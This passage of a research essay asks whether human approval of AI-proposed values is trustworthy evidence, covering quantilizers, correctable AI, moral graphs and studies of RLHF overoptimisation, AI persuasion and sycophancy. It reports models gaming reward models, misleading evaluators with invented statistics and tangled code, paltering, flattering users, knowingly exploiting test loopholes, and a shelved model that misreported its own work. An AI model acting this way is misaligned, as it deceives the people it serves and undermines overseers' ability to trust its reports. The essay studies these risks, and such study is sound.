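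A third objection was that people can reason their way out of many traps, and that explicit reasoning has worked well far from the conditions in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that reason and intuition can check each other, but both can fail in the same direction, and he cited Nazism and cults as cases where other humans overcame both. Intuition is also sometimes safer than reason. One reader pointed out that people may feel it is wrong to kill a whole class of people even when a grand theory calls for it. An account of good reflection that only adds more argument would remove this intuitive check, which is one of the few protections people already have.

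### When the thing endorsed has produced the endorsement

We learn less from people's agreement with a set of values if those values helped to produce the agreement. There is already a real case of this, though with an AI agreeing rather than people. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Carlsmith helped to write, describes the values and character the company wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic hopes that Claude will endorse these values on careful reflection. The company asks current models for feedback on the document and wants to hear about any disagreement.

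But Anthropic also trains Claude on the constitution. Claude models use it to write training data and to rank possible answers, and later models can learn from both. Successful training would make a model agree with a good constitution, and probably with a flawed one too, so the model's agreement is weak evidence that the constitution is right. Disagreement is more informative because it persists despite training toward agreement, although it could also come from a fault in the training.

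Anthropic writes that it does not want Claude's safety to be "contingent on Claude accepting this reasoning", and it asks Claude not to undermine human oversight even when Claude is confident that it is right. Anthropic also wants Claude to endorse its values because values merely imposed on someone tend to be brittle and may crack under pressure. That reason applies to bad values as well as good ones. If people in a society sincerely endorsed a bad target, it would be harder to get rid of than one imposed on them.

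People advised by an AI are in a better position than Claude, because parents, friends and quarrels shaped their thinking before the AI did. Their agreement with the AI's account of their values therefore doesn't come only from the AI. But the more of their thinking the AI has since supplied, the weaker that agreement is as evidence that the account is right.

Suppose half of all proposed value models are good, and that people left to themselves would endorse 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Their endorsement then raises the chance that a model is good from 50% to 80%. Now add an adviser who reverses three-quarters of all refusals, whatever the quality of the model. People endorse 95% of the good models and 80% of the bad ones, and the chance that an endorsed model is good falls to

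0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%.

Their approval is now almost no evidence that a model is good. Refusals are rarer than before but are equally strong evidence against a model, because a model that people refuse has a 20% chance of being good with or without the adviser. This assumes that the adviser is equally persuasive about good and bad models, which experiments would need to test. A country could also keep some of its citizens away from the AI's advice and ask them separately, though they would miss whatever the AI had got right.

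## The view that no final target should be put up for approval

If an AI adviser can make people's approval almost worthless as evidence, asking them to approve a final target at all may be a mistake. Researchers who want to avoid asking disagree about what to do instead. Some would let an AI propose futures or value models but stop it from searching for the one people like most. Others would have AIs follow instructions and accept correction while people leave the final target open. The most radical proposal is to replace the single value model with many smaller agreements that people can revise.

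### Settling for good enough

Armstrong's answer to siren and marketing worlds is satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough. People would call a future acceptable if they thought it was pretty good, then choose at random among the acceptable ones. Acceptable futures should far outnumber siren and marketing worlds, so a random choice would probably avoid both.

He also considers ranking a limited random sample. A thousand random futures would almost certainly include no traps, but probably nothing worth having either, and he guesses that people would need at least a trillion to find good ones. When a critic questioned this, he gave an illustration in which 1 future in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and 1 in 10¹²⁰ is a trap. What comes top then depends on the size of the search:

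| Futures searched | Acceptable futures expected | Traps expected | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ | A future nobody wants |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | An acceptable future |
| 10¹³⁰ | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁰ | A trap |

So there is a safe size, but people could find it only if they knew roughly how rare traps are. One reader suggested going through futures in random order and taking the first that passes inspection, and Armstrong agreed that this was better. With his numbers, the first future to pass would be a trap only about once in 10²⁰ searches, however long each search took.

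Armstrong made up these proportions, and the critic wanted a reason to believe anything like them. Perhaps, among futures that pass inspection, how good a future looks is unrelated to how good it is. The best-looking future would then be as good on average as a random one that passed, and choosing one that looks less good would gain nothing. Another reader answered that real improvements get harder to find near the top, while human biases stay about as easy to exploit. The critic accepted this for things that people have already worked hard to improve, but pointed out that lowering the bar for appearance doesn't make a random future better in any other way, so someone has to select for those other qualities too.

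The critic seems right, which means that where the candidates come from matters as much as how hard the AI searches. Armstrong's most practical suggestion addresses both. He imagines people facing 25 yes-or-no decisions that could shape humanity's future, such as which of 25 very different AIs to switch on. That gives 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million, possible futures. This is few enough that a trap is unlikely to be among them, and because the decisions are important, some of the futures are likely to be acceptable. But none of the 25 AIs can be one that searches for whatever passes inspection, because switching it on would restart the search that people were trying to avoid.

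### Choosing from options people already trust

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned a similar idea into a precise design called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a source of options that people trust, such as actions a human would be likely to take. It ranks these options by score and picks one at random from the top fraction.

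Suppose the source is the value models that thoughtful people would write, and 1 in 10 million of these is a trap. The quantilizer picks from the top thousandth, which contains 10,000 of every 10 million drafts. At worst, the one trap is among those 10,000, so the chance of picking it is at most

1,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 1/10,000.

In general, picking from the top fraction q makes any option at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the original source. This limit holds even if nobody knows what the traps look like or how much higher than the honest drafts they score. A team that couldn't rank millions of drafts could collect 1,000 at random and take the best. The same limit would apply, because the chance that the 1,000 include a trap is at most 1 in 10,000.

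This protection depends on traps being very rare in the source. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with a single rotten one, but raises the question of where a trusted source would come from. A source of value models may contain many flawed ones. If 1 draft in 1,000 has a fatal flaw, the upper limit on the chance of picking such a draft from the top thousandth is 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1, which is no protection. Even 1 in 1,000 may be optimistic, since Hibbard meant well when he proposed his goal and informed people found PCEV reasonable for years.

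Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, partly because the risks multiply. Picking from the top thousandth twice can make a bad outcome up to a million times as likely, which would raise a chance of 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10. A team that kept revising its drafts and picking from the top of each new batch could lose its protection in the same way.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the AI's score was a poor guide to what the designer wanted. In one, the designer wanted a robot to hop forward but scored it for leaning forward, and an AI that maximised the score leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring recordings of human play, and they beat the maximising AI at all three tasks. Compared with an AI that copied all the recordings,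 a quantilizer that used the top 1% did clearly better at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse at the other two tasks.

Carey also proves that quantilizing gives the best guarantee only if options can hide large harms but not large benefits. Suppose a source of drafts is fine on average only because a few drafts with enormous hidden benefits offset a few with enormous hidden harms. The top drafts could then include all the harms and none of the benefits. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey says that for a fully general, autonomous task we should assume hidden effects can be huge in both directions, and that only copying humans is then safe in theory. Running a society as a sovereign AI is surely such a task. The limit on the chance of picking a trap would still hold, but the average harm would have no limit.

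Using human drafts removes one danger, since no human writer is superhumanly persuasive. However, the AI may still write the summary that people read before they decide. If it can search freely for the most convincing summary, it can mislead them even when humans wrote the drafts.

Using a quantilizer sacrifices quality. People turned to the AI because they doubted they could write a good value model themselves, and a quantilizer gives them something a person might have written anyway. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which surveys ways to make advanced AI safe, predicts that making an AI optimise less strongly would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. It presents limiting how far ahead an AI learns to plan as more promising, and cites an experiment in which this, combined with human approval of each step, prevented AIs from gaming their scores through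 multi-step plans. An AI adviser trained this way would gain nothing from spending months preparing people to accept a later proposal, but it could still learn to make each piece of advice look better than it was.

### Leaving the target open

A correctable AI does what people ask and lets them change its instructions or switch it off. The case for it is that people can learn from their mistakes. Someone who catches 60% of fatal flaws in one review would miss about 6% (0.4³) after three independent reviews. They could also base each review on what the AI had done, which is much easier to judge than a forecast of the next few decades.

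Repeated review works only if the damage can be repaired and the reviews are independent. A reviewer who doesn't know what to look for will probably miss the same flaw all three times. The AI may also have been advising the reviewers between reviews, so that its mistakes seem normal to them by the third.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an ideal assistant that would reduce this danger. It doesn't assume that it knows what a person values, and it accepts that some choices are hard because neither option is clearly better. It helps people understand those choices without pretending to know the answer, and it lets their values change without manipulating them. If the family's adviser worked this way, he would explain what each house would mean for the grandmother and let the family decide, without needing them to sign a thirty-year plan.

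Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would train such an assistant on people's judgments of what good assistance is. This brings back the problem of approval on a smaller scale, because an assistant that only seems to respect people's autonomy might get the same ratings as one that does.

Users may also want an obedient AI to persuade other people. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks an AI to win votes for a political party. The AI can follow this instruction faithfully and, under pressure from rival campaigns, develop messages so persuasive that they damage everyone's ability to think about politics. People then endorse something because an AI was good at convincing them, even though nobody has put a value model up for approval.

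The main objection to leaving the target open is that someone will have to choose one eventually. In Cederborg's scenarios, the people who choose do so in a hurry because they are about to lose power. The objection assumes that somebody will build a sovereign AI, which isn't certain. But people can avoid the choice forever only if every group able to build one keeps holding back. The temptation to build one is obvious, since an AI that waits for human decisions is slower than one that doesn't.

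People could also hand over control without deciding to. A government might let an AI manage hospital admissions one year and school budgets the next. The government could reverse each decision at first, but after twenty years there might be nobody left who knew how to do the work. The way the AI ran these services would then be the country's target in practice, although nobody had seen it written down.

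Waiting is still valuable if people use the time well. In twenty years, they could look for flaws in many proposed targets and learn from smaller decisions how far to trust an AI's advice. If they did neither, they would face the same choice with less practice at thinking for themselves.

### Many agreements instead of one target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a single target for everyone makes sense in the first place. The usual mathematical case for one comes from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person's preferences are consistent enough to write as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and that the same is true of the AI's. If the AI must prefer any outcome that everybody prefers, its utility function has to be a weighted sum of theirs:

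U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people often have no settled preference between two very different things, so no such function describes them. Even if one did, the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and there is no neutral way to compare one person's gain with another's loss.

The mountain villages show how much the choice of scale matters. Suppose that emptying them would benefit 9.9 million city people by 1 unit each and harm 100,000 villagers. If the harm to each villager is 50 units, the country gains 4.9 million units overall. If it is 100 units, the country loses 100,000 units. Nobody can measure which figure is right, so an AI that proposed the scale could decide what happens to the villages through what would look like a technical detail.

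They also have practical objections. Working out the best plan for everyone is too hard to compute, and no company or government with a realistic chance of building such an AI has an incentive to make it impartial. The AI would also concentrate enormous power, and there is a serious risk that it would impose its creators' values on everyone else. These objections apply to almost any sovereign AI, however good its value model.

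The proposed alternative is to have many AIs, each following standards that the people it affects have negotiated for its role. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road. An AI that writes stories might have to respect a veto by copyright holders, even if most of its users would enjoy the copied work. The standards could change as people's norms changed, so no agreement would have to be final.

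Persuasion should be less dangerous under such an arrangement because each agreement covers less, people can see its results sooner, and those who dislike it can reopen the negotiation. However, negotiating is slow and may fail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that when people haven't reached an agreement, AIs could follow the norms those people *would* agree to. Someone then has to work out what those norms are, and if an AI does it, people must again judge an AI's account of what they want.

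With many separate agreements, people can also miss harms that build up from several sources. One AI might find jobs for young villagers, another might find them flats in the city, and a third might recommend schools for their children. Even if each AI followed its own standards perfectly, the villages would still empty without anyone having agreed to it. Bob found this problem in a single value model by reading its clauses, but if the rules were spread across dozens of agreements, there might be no single document that showed it.

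### A map of wiser values

Klingefjord and colleagues tested a way of collecting the values that such AIs might follow. They asked 500 Americans, representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation, what a chatbot should consider when it answers a difficult question. Participants could choose from three questions: a Christian girl asking for advice about an abortion, a parent asking how to make a ten-year-old behave, or someone asking what weapons the January 6th rioters used.

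GPT-4 interviewed each participant and tried to get past slogans. If someone wrote that abortion is murder, it would ask about choices they had made in their own lives and what they had paid attention to. It then listed these things on a "values card" that the participant could edit. Almost all participants (97%) ended up with a card.

GPT-4 also wrote stories about imaginary people who moved from one card's value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each one had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The result, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows.

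They used PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages, to find the winning values. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that ranks highly. If five values point to value A, and only A points to value D, then D scores slightly higher than A under PageRank's usual settings. The researchers hope that this gives more weight to expertise. In their study, "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among participants who had had or considered an abortion. As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a plain count of votes.

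About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair place. They also rated it higher than other participants rated a process in which people vote on each other's written statements. But these results don't show how an AI that followed the graph would behave, since Klingefjord and colleagues hadn't yet trained one on it. The graph also had no recommendation for about 4% of value conflicts, and the researchers expect it to do poorly in situations very unlike any that humans have faced.

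The evidence that the process resists manipulation is weaker. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that people struggle to fake a value they have never lived by, because they don't know what someone who holds it pays attention to. They found that people whose first messages sounded ideological felt as well represented by their cards as everyone else did. This is encouraging, but people might feel equally well represented if a persuasive interviewer had talked them into their cards. The researchers claim only that the process is robust with well-meaning participants, and leave malicious ones for later work.

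Persuasion could enter even more easily through GPT-4's stories, because they were meant to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk and call for more research on how far a convincing story can sway people. With 500 participants reading three stories each, there were at most 1,500 answers for the 100 arrows, or about 15 per arrow. Eight people could therefore decide a typical arrow, and in the example with A and D, a single arrow decides which value wins. Researchers could test for persuasion by showing other participants a story in which someone moves from D to A instead. If most of them thought that this person had also become wiser, the arrow would reflect the storytelling more than the values.

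Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligent AI could one day add its own values and arrows to the graph for people to check. The AI would then be proposing a value model one step at a time. Small steps are easier to judge than a complete value model, but errors can build up along a chain. If each arrow has a 95% chance of being a real improvement, the chance that all 20 arrows in a chain are real improvements is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The study found some evidence that people's judgments carry over from one arrow to the next, but the researchers say that longer chains need more testing. People could protect themselves by comparing the last value in a chain directly with the first, though the AI would probably have a persuasive explanation for that comparison too.

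## Does training for approval pull seeming good apart from being good?

The views so far disagree partly about whether training an AI on people's approval makes its answers better or only more convincing. Experiments can test this. Companies have trained chatbots on approval for years, so there is evidence, though hardly any of it is about value models.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read two answers to the same question and say which they prefer. A second AI, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving every answer a score. Under the standard formula, the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

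1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Developers use a reward model to score the chatbot's answers because people are too slow and expensive to rate every one. If answer A scores one point higher than another answer, people choose A about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, they choose it about 88% of the time. The chatbot then answers many more questions, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common.

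RLHF therefore trains a chatbot for predicted approval. Predicted approval can differ from what people actually approve of, which can differ from what is good for them. Suppose the family's adviser was trained on ratings from a bad predictor of the family's taste. He might write plans that the predictor rates highly and the family hates, but the family would refuse to sign them. The worrying plans are the ones that the family would love and sign even though they are bad for the family.

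### Optimising against an imperfect judge

The classic experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so researchers at OpenAI instead treated a large reward model's score as the true quality of an answer. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and optimised a chatbot to score well on them.

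The true score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, even as the smaller model's score went on rising. When the chatbot wrote n answers and kept the one with the highest score, the true score R followed a simple curve:

R = d × (α − β × d).

Here d measures how much the chosen answers differ from the chatbot's usual ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The number α is how fast quality improves at first, and β is how strongly the judge's errors then reduce it.

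Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. Quality then peaks when the chatbot picks the best of about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers, the most the researchers tried, it would lose only about 7% of the peak gain, and losing all of it would take about 200 billion answers. Quality falls slowly after the peak because d grows so slowly with the number of answers. Reinforcement learning can take a chatbot much further from where it started, since each step of training builds on the last.

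Since quality fell, the researchers' reward models can't have fitted the bell-curve case, in which value keeps rising however hard the AI searches. The researchers mainly blame rules that stop working at extremes. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better, which is true of ordinary answers but not of extremely long ones.

Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much more data helps. They used a stand-in judge with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

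√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows. More optimisation helps until K reaches roughly log M, after which it risks doing harm. More comparisons also help, but extremely slowly. To double the gain that its comparisons can support, a team has to raise their number to the fourth power, so a team with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion.

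If anything like this holds for value models, people's approval can support only a modest search for better ones. A country could perhaps collect three million comparisons between draft value models, but the possible gain in quality would be only a little over a third larger than with three thousand. Aouad and colleagues also cite work that found the same rise and fall in training methods with no separate reward model. Other researchers have reduced the fall by combining several reward models or by lowering the scores of answers whose estimated reward is uncertain.

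In a more extreme test, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, attacked a reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark. They had a language model write answers, then turned the answers into nonsense by swapping each piece of text for another according to a fixed table. They trained the language model on the scores the reward model gave the nonsense. By the end of training, the nonsense averaged 43.8 points, against 17.5 for answers by GPT-5, and all 800 nonsense answers in the test scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same question. Taken literally, the formula above converts the gap between those averages into a chance of about four in a trillion that a person would prefer the GPT-5 answer.

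Random text scored below zero, so the reward model doesn't give high scores to all nonsense. Only a search could find the particular nonsense that scores well. This supports Armstrong's claim that a judge can be reliable on ordinary cases and still fail badly on whatever a hard search turns up. But Zhang and colleagues had removed the usual penalty for straying far from normal text, and any person could see that the winning answers were gibberish. To learn whether training for approval misleads an audience, researchers have to use people as the judges.

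### The study with human judges, and its bugs

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) did this with two tasks. In the reading task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it and write their own tests. Evaluators earned more when they were right.

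The most important measure is how often people accepted an answer that was wrong:

| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

The rises that Wen and colleagues summarise as "24.1%" and "18.3%" are in percentage points. In relative terms, both rates rose by about 60%. People also approved of the models' answers more often overall, by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct.

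The evaluators' comments suggest how the trained models did it. On the reading task, they invented statistics or quoted selectively, and their arguments no longer contradicted themselves. On the programming task, they wrote tangled code that passed the few simple tests an evaluator had time to write. One such program passed only 27% of the benchmark's full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but its code was so clear that evaluators could easily find its mistake.

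This became a popular example of ordinary training teaching an AI to mislead people. But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the training code cut them off after 482, so the model usually lacked the text it needed to work out the right answer. The reward models weren't given the passage at all, so they could only reward answers for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

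They then corrected one of the three experiments, the reading task with the general reward model. They used a newer model that could take in the whole passage, let it reason before answering, and showed the passage to the reward model too. This time accuracy rose with the reward model's score. When they shortened the passages again, accuracy was much lower but no longer fell as the score rose. So the missing text can't be the whole explanation, and the newer model or the reasoning step must also have made a difference.

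Chandna and colleagues' reanalysis didn't repeat the human evaluations or correct the other two experiments. In the programming experiment, the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of that result. Wen and colleagues replied that many developers shorten texts this way, and that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because busy people can't check long documents either.

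The reanalysis doesn't dispute that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, but it casts doubt on the claim that standard RLHF was responsible. On the reading task, the study shows that when neither the model nor its judge can find the truth, training for approval produces a model that sounds right. That situation is unrealistic for a reading test but close to normal for a value model, whose audience can't look up how the next thirty years will go. However, the AI would probably know much more than its audience, so an experiment in which the model has the facts and its judge doesn't would be more relevant.

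### An assistant that knows more than the shopper

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. In the experiment, an AI shopping assistant has information about each product's features, while the shopper sees only the price. The shopper asks for a particular feature. The researchers control whether the assistant knows that the cheapest product has it, knows that it doesn't, or has no information about it. They compared a small language model before and after RLHF that rewarded it for users' immediate satisfaction.

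| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Because the three situations were equally common, we can calculate how much a shopper should trust the assistant's claim that the product has the feature. Before RLHF, the assistant had information confirming the claim in 87.5 / (87.5 + 20.9 + 11.8), or about 73%, of the cases where it made it. After RLHF, this fell to 39%. Satisfaction rose, with more than 80% of responses getting the top rating, a 48% increase.

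Training could have had this effect by confusing the model about the products. To check, Liang and colleagues asked it separately whether each claim was true and treated the probability it gave as its belief. They calculated an index that is 0 when the model's claims depend completely on its beliefs and 1 when the two are unrelated. RLHF raised this index by about 0.29. The model's beliefs were still fairly accurate, but what it told the shopper depended on them much less. Giving such a model better information about people wouldn't make its account of their values more honest.

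The most harmful behavior after training was paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, such as praising a fund's strong past returns without mentioning its high risks. Paltering lowered the researchers' measure of how well purchases served the shoppers by 0.49 points before RLHF and by 0.89 points afterwards, while the effect of unsupported claims hardly changed. An audience that checked every sentence of a proposal for falsehoods would miss paltering. The family's adviser palters when he describes the bigger house accurately and never mentions the grandmother.

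These effects were much smaller outside the shop. In 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant, the four types of misleading language that the researchers tracked became only about 8 to 10 points more common. An AI did the labelling, and it agreed with the majority of human judges in 70% to 90% of cases. The training signal was also poor, since it was based on how pleased people were before they had used what they had bought. A developer could wait and ask them afterwards, but an AI may act on a value model for decades before people can judge the results.

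### How a small preference for agreement grows

The shopping assistant tells people what they hope is true about a product. A related habit is sycophancy, which includes agreeing with someone's false beliefs. An AI could win approval for a value model in a similar way, by telling people that their present opinions are exactly what they would think after long reflection.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove when training makes this habit worse. In their model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × score), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here β is the strength of the training and is unrelated to the β in the earlier curve. Under weak training, sycophancy grows if agreeing answers score higher on average than answers that correct the user. Raters can cause this gap, because a reward model trained on the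 judgments of people who like agreement will learn to score it higher.

RLHF makes a chatbot more honest or less honest depending on what people reward. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and agreement gets half a point more reward than correction. Training at a strength of 1 raises the rate of agreement to 41%, and training at a strength of 4 raises it to 76%. If correction got the extra half-point instead, the stronger training would cut agreement to about 5%.

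Strong training can favor agreement even when honest answers score higher on average, as Shapira and colleagues also point out. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% are so charming that they score 5. Corrections then average 1, and agreeing answers average 0.05. Training at a strength of 1 slightly reduces agreement, from 30% to 28%. Training at a strength of 2 raises it to 93%, because nearly all the probability goes to the rare charming answers. A developer who tested the chatbot after the gentler training would conclude that the method was safe.

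In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favoured agreement, and that this changed the chatbot's behaviour in every set-up they tried. They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. To measure sycophancy in their sense, a developer needs questions on which the user's belief is known to be false. Such questions are easy to write in arithmetic or medicine, but nobody has a similar list of people's false beliefs about their own values.

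In the best-known case outside the laboratory, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, in 2025 because the update flattered users too much. OpenAI said that training had given too much weight to short-term signals of what people liked, which Shapira and colleagues cite as consistent with their theory. Nobody designed the update to flatter users, so the case is better evidence than most experiments that the problem can arise in normal commercial practice. But the signals came from ordinary users, and paid raters with instructions and more time may reward different things.

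People noticed the flattery, and OpenAI was able to withdraw the update. With a value model, people might not notice the flattery, and the developer might not be able to withdraw the model. The flattery people catch is the kind they find embarrassing, so a developer who responds only to complaints may remove the clumsy flattery and leave the rest.

### From pleasing a judge to deceiving it

None of the training described so far required a model that sets out to deceive. But some evidence suggests that training against a weak judge can teach a model to knowingly exploit the judge's weaknesses. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to write programs and rewarded them for passing a set of tests with loopholes. The models kept getting better at passing these tests, but their results on a complete set of tests improved for a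 while and then collapsed.

The model's written reasoning on one sorting problem shows the change. Early in training, the model sorted the list properly. Later it submitted a fake object, coded to count as equal to whatever it was compared with, and its reasoning treated this as a valid solution. By the end, it wrote that the trick didn't solve the problem but would pass the tests, and submitted it anyway. Something like an honest error had become something like deception, although the reward hadn't changed. Tests rather than people graded the work, and the researchers had left the loopholes in on purpose, so we can't tell from this study how often training on human approval would have the same result.

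In a more recent case, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026, having planned to release it in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for how it reported its work to the user. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become better at finishing complex tasks, so its ability increased while its reporting became less reliable.

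An AI's false report about its own work is close to what people should fear from an AI that describes their values, because in both cases they depend on the AI for information they can't easily get elsewhere. But the public accounts don't establish that GPT-6.1 Astra meant to mislead anyone, or that training for approval was the cause. OpenAI is still looking for the cause and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, plans to use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. This can reward accuracy if OpenAI compares the model's reports with a record of what the model did. But if OpenAI relies on how honest the reports seem, the training could make them more convincing without making them more accurate.

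### An experiment with real plans

Researchers can measure how far approval diverges from quality in these experiments because the tasks have answer keys. A passage supports one option or the other, and a product either has the feature or lacks it. People judging a value model would have no answer key and would have to rely on appearances even more than the evaluators did, so the results could understate the danger. They could also overstate it. Most of the judges were short of time, information or both, and most of the models had fewer than ten billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A careful audience with months to deliberate might do much better. Figures like 65% or 84.5% from these studies are not estimates of the chance that people would accept a bad value model.

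Nobody has measured how people judge an AI's plan for their lives after they have seen the results. To do this, researchers could recruit ordinary families with a real decision to make, such as whether to move or how to share the care of an elderly relative, and have an AI write each family a plan. They would need three versions of the same AI: one trained on how much families like a plan when they sign it, one trained on how they rate it a year later, and one with no training on ratings. They would assign each family one version at random.

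A year later, each family would say whether it was glad it had signed. In case the AI had talked the family into liking its plan, a separate panel that knew everything that had happened but had never read the AI's arguments would also judge whether the family should be glad. With about 360 families per version, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in later approval from 70% to 60%.

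The researchers should train the version trained on signatures at several strengths, because Armstrong's argument concerns what happens as the search becomes more intensive. If later approval keeps rising with the strength of the training, then appeal and substance go together over that range, as in the friendly case. If later approval rises and then falls while more and more families sign, the researchers will have found the OpenAI curve in plans about how to live, and will know roughly where it turns.

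The study would still miss harms that take decades to appear. It would also miss an AI that writes good plans only while it believes researchers are checking them.

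## Can AI talk people into a worse answer as easily as a better one?

The imaginary adviser who reversed three-quarters of people's refusals argued equally well for bad and good value models, but a real AI may not. If true claims are easier to argue for than false ones, a persuasive AI is less dangerous, because its skill helps it more when it argues for models people ought to accept.

The advantage would have to be large, though. Suppose again that half of all proposed value models are good, and that people left to themselves endorse 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The adviser now reverses 75% of the refusals of good models but only 25% of the refusals of bad ones. People endorse 95% of the good models and 40% of the bad, so the chance that an endorsed model is good is

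0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40) ≈ 70%.

Before the adviser arrived, a model that people approved had an 80% chance of being good. That chance is now lower, even though he is three times as persuasive when he is right, because people had refused most of the bad models and he therefore had far more refusals of bad models to reverse than of good ones. To keep the chance at 80%, he could reverse only about 5% of the refusals of bad models. Refusal does become stronger evidence that a model is bad. A model that people still refuse has an 8% chance of being good, down from 20%.

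### Out-arguing champion debaters

AI is already very good at changing people's minds in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people, and published their plans before collecting the data. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political instead.

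| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's side, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters were well placed to win. They included four world champions, chose the topics, and had about eight hours of paid preparation and prizes of up to £1,000. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that an older model, Llama 3.1, did only about as well as experienced human debaters in a more formal contest, winning 51.2% of 100 debates. Raters thought it clearer and more confident than the humans, but no more convincing.

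The fourth experiment used real money. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to narrow the gap by coaching the debaters and by restricting the AI. They gave 43 of the debaters a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have said instead. The debaters improved by about one point, which may be chance. Debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did exactly as well as the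 coached debaters.

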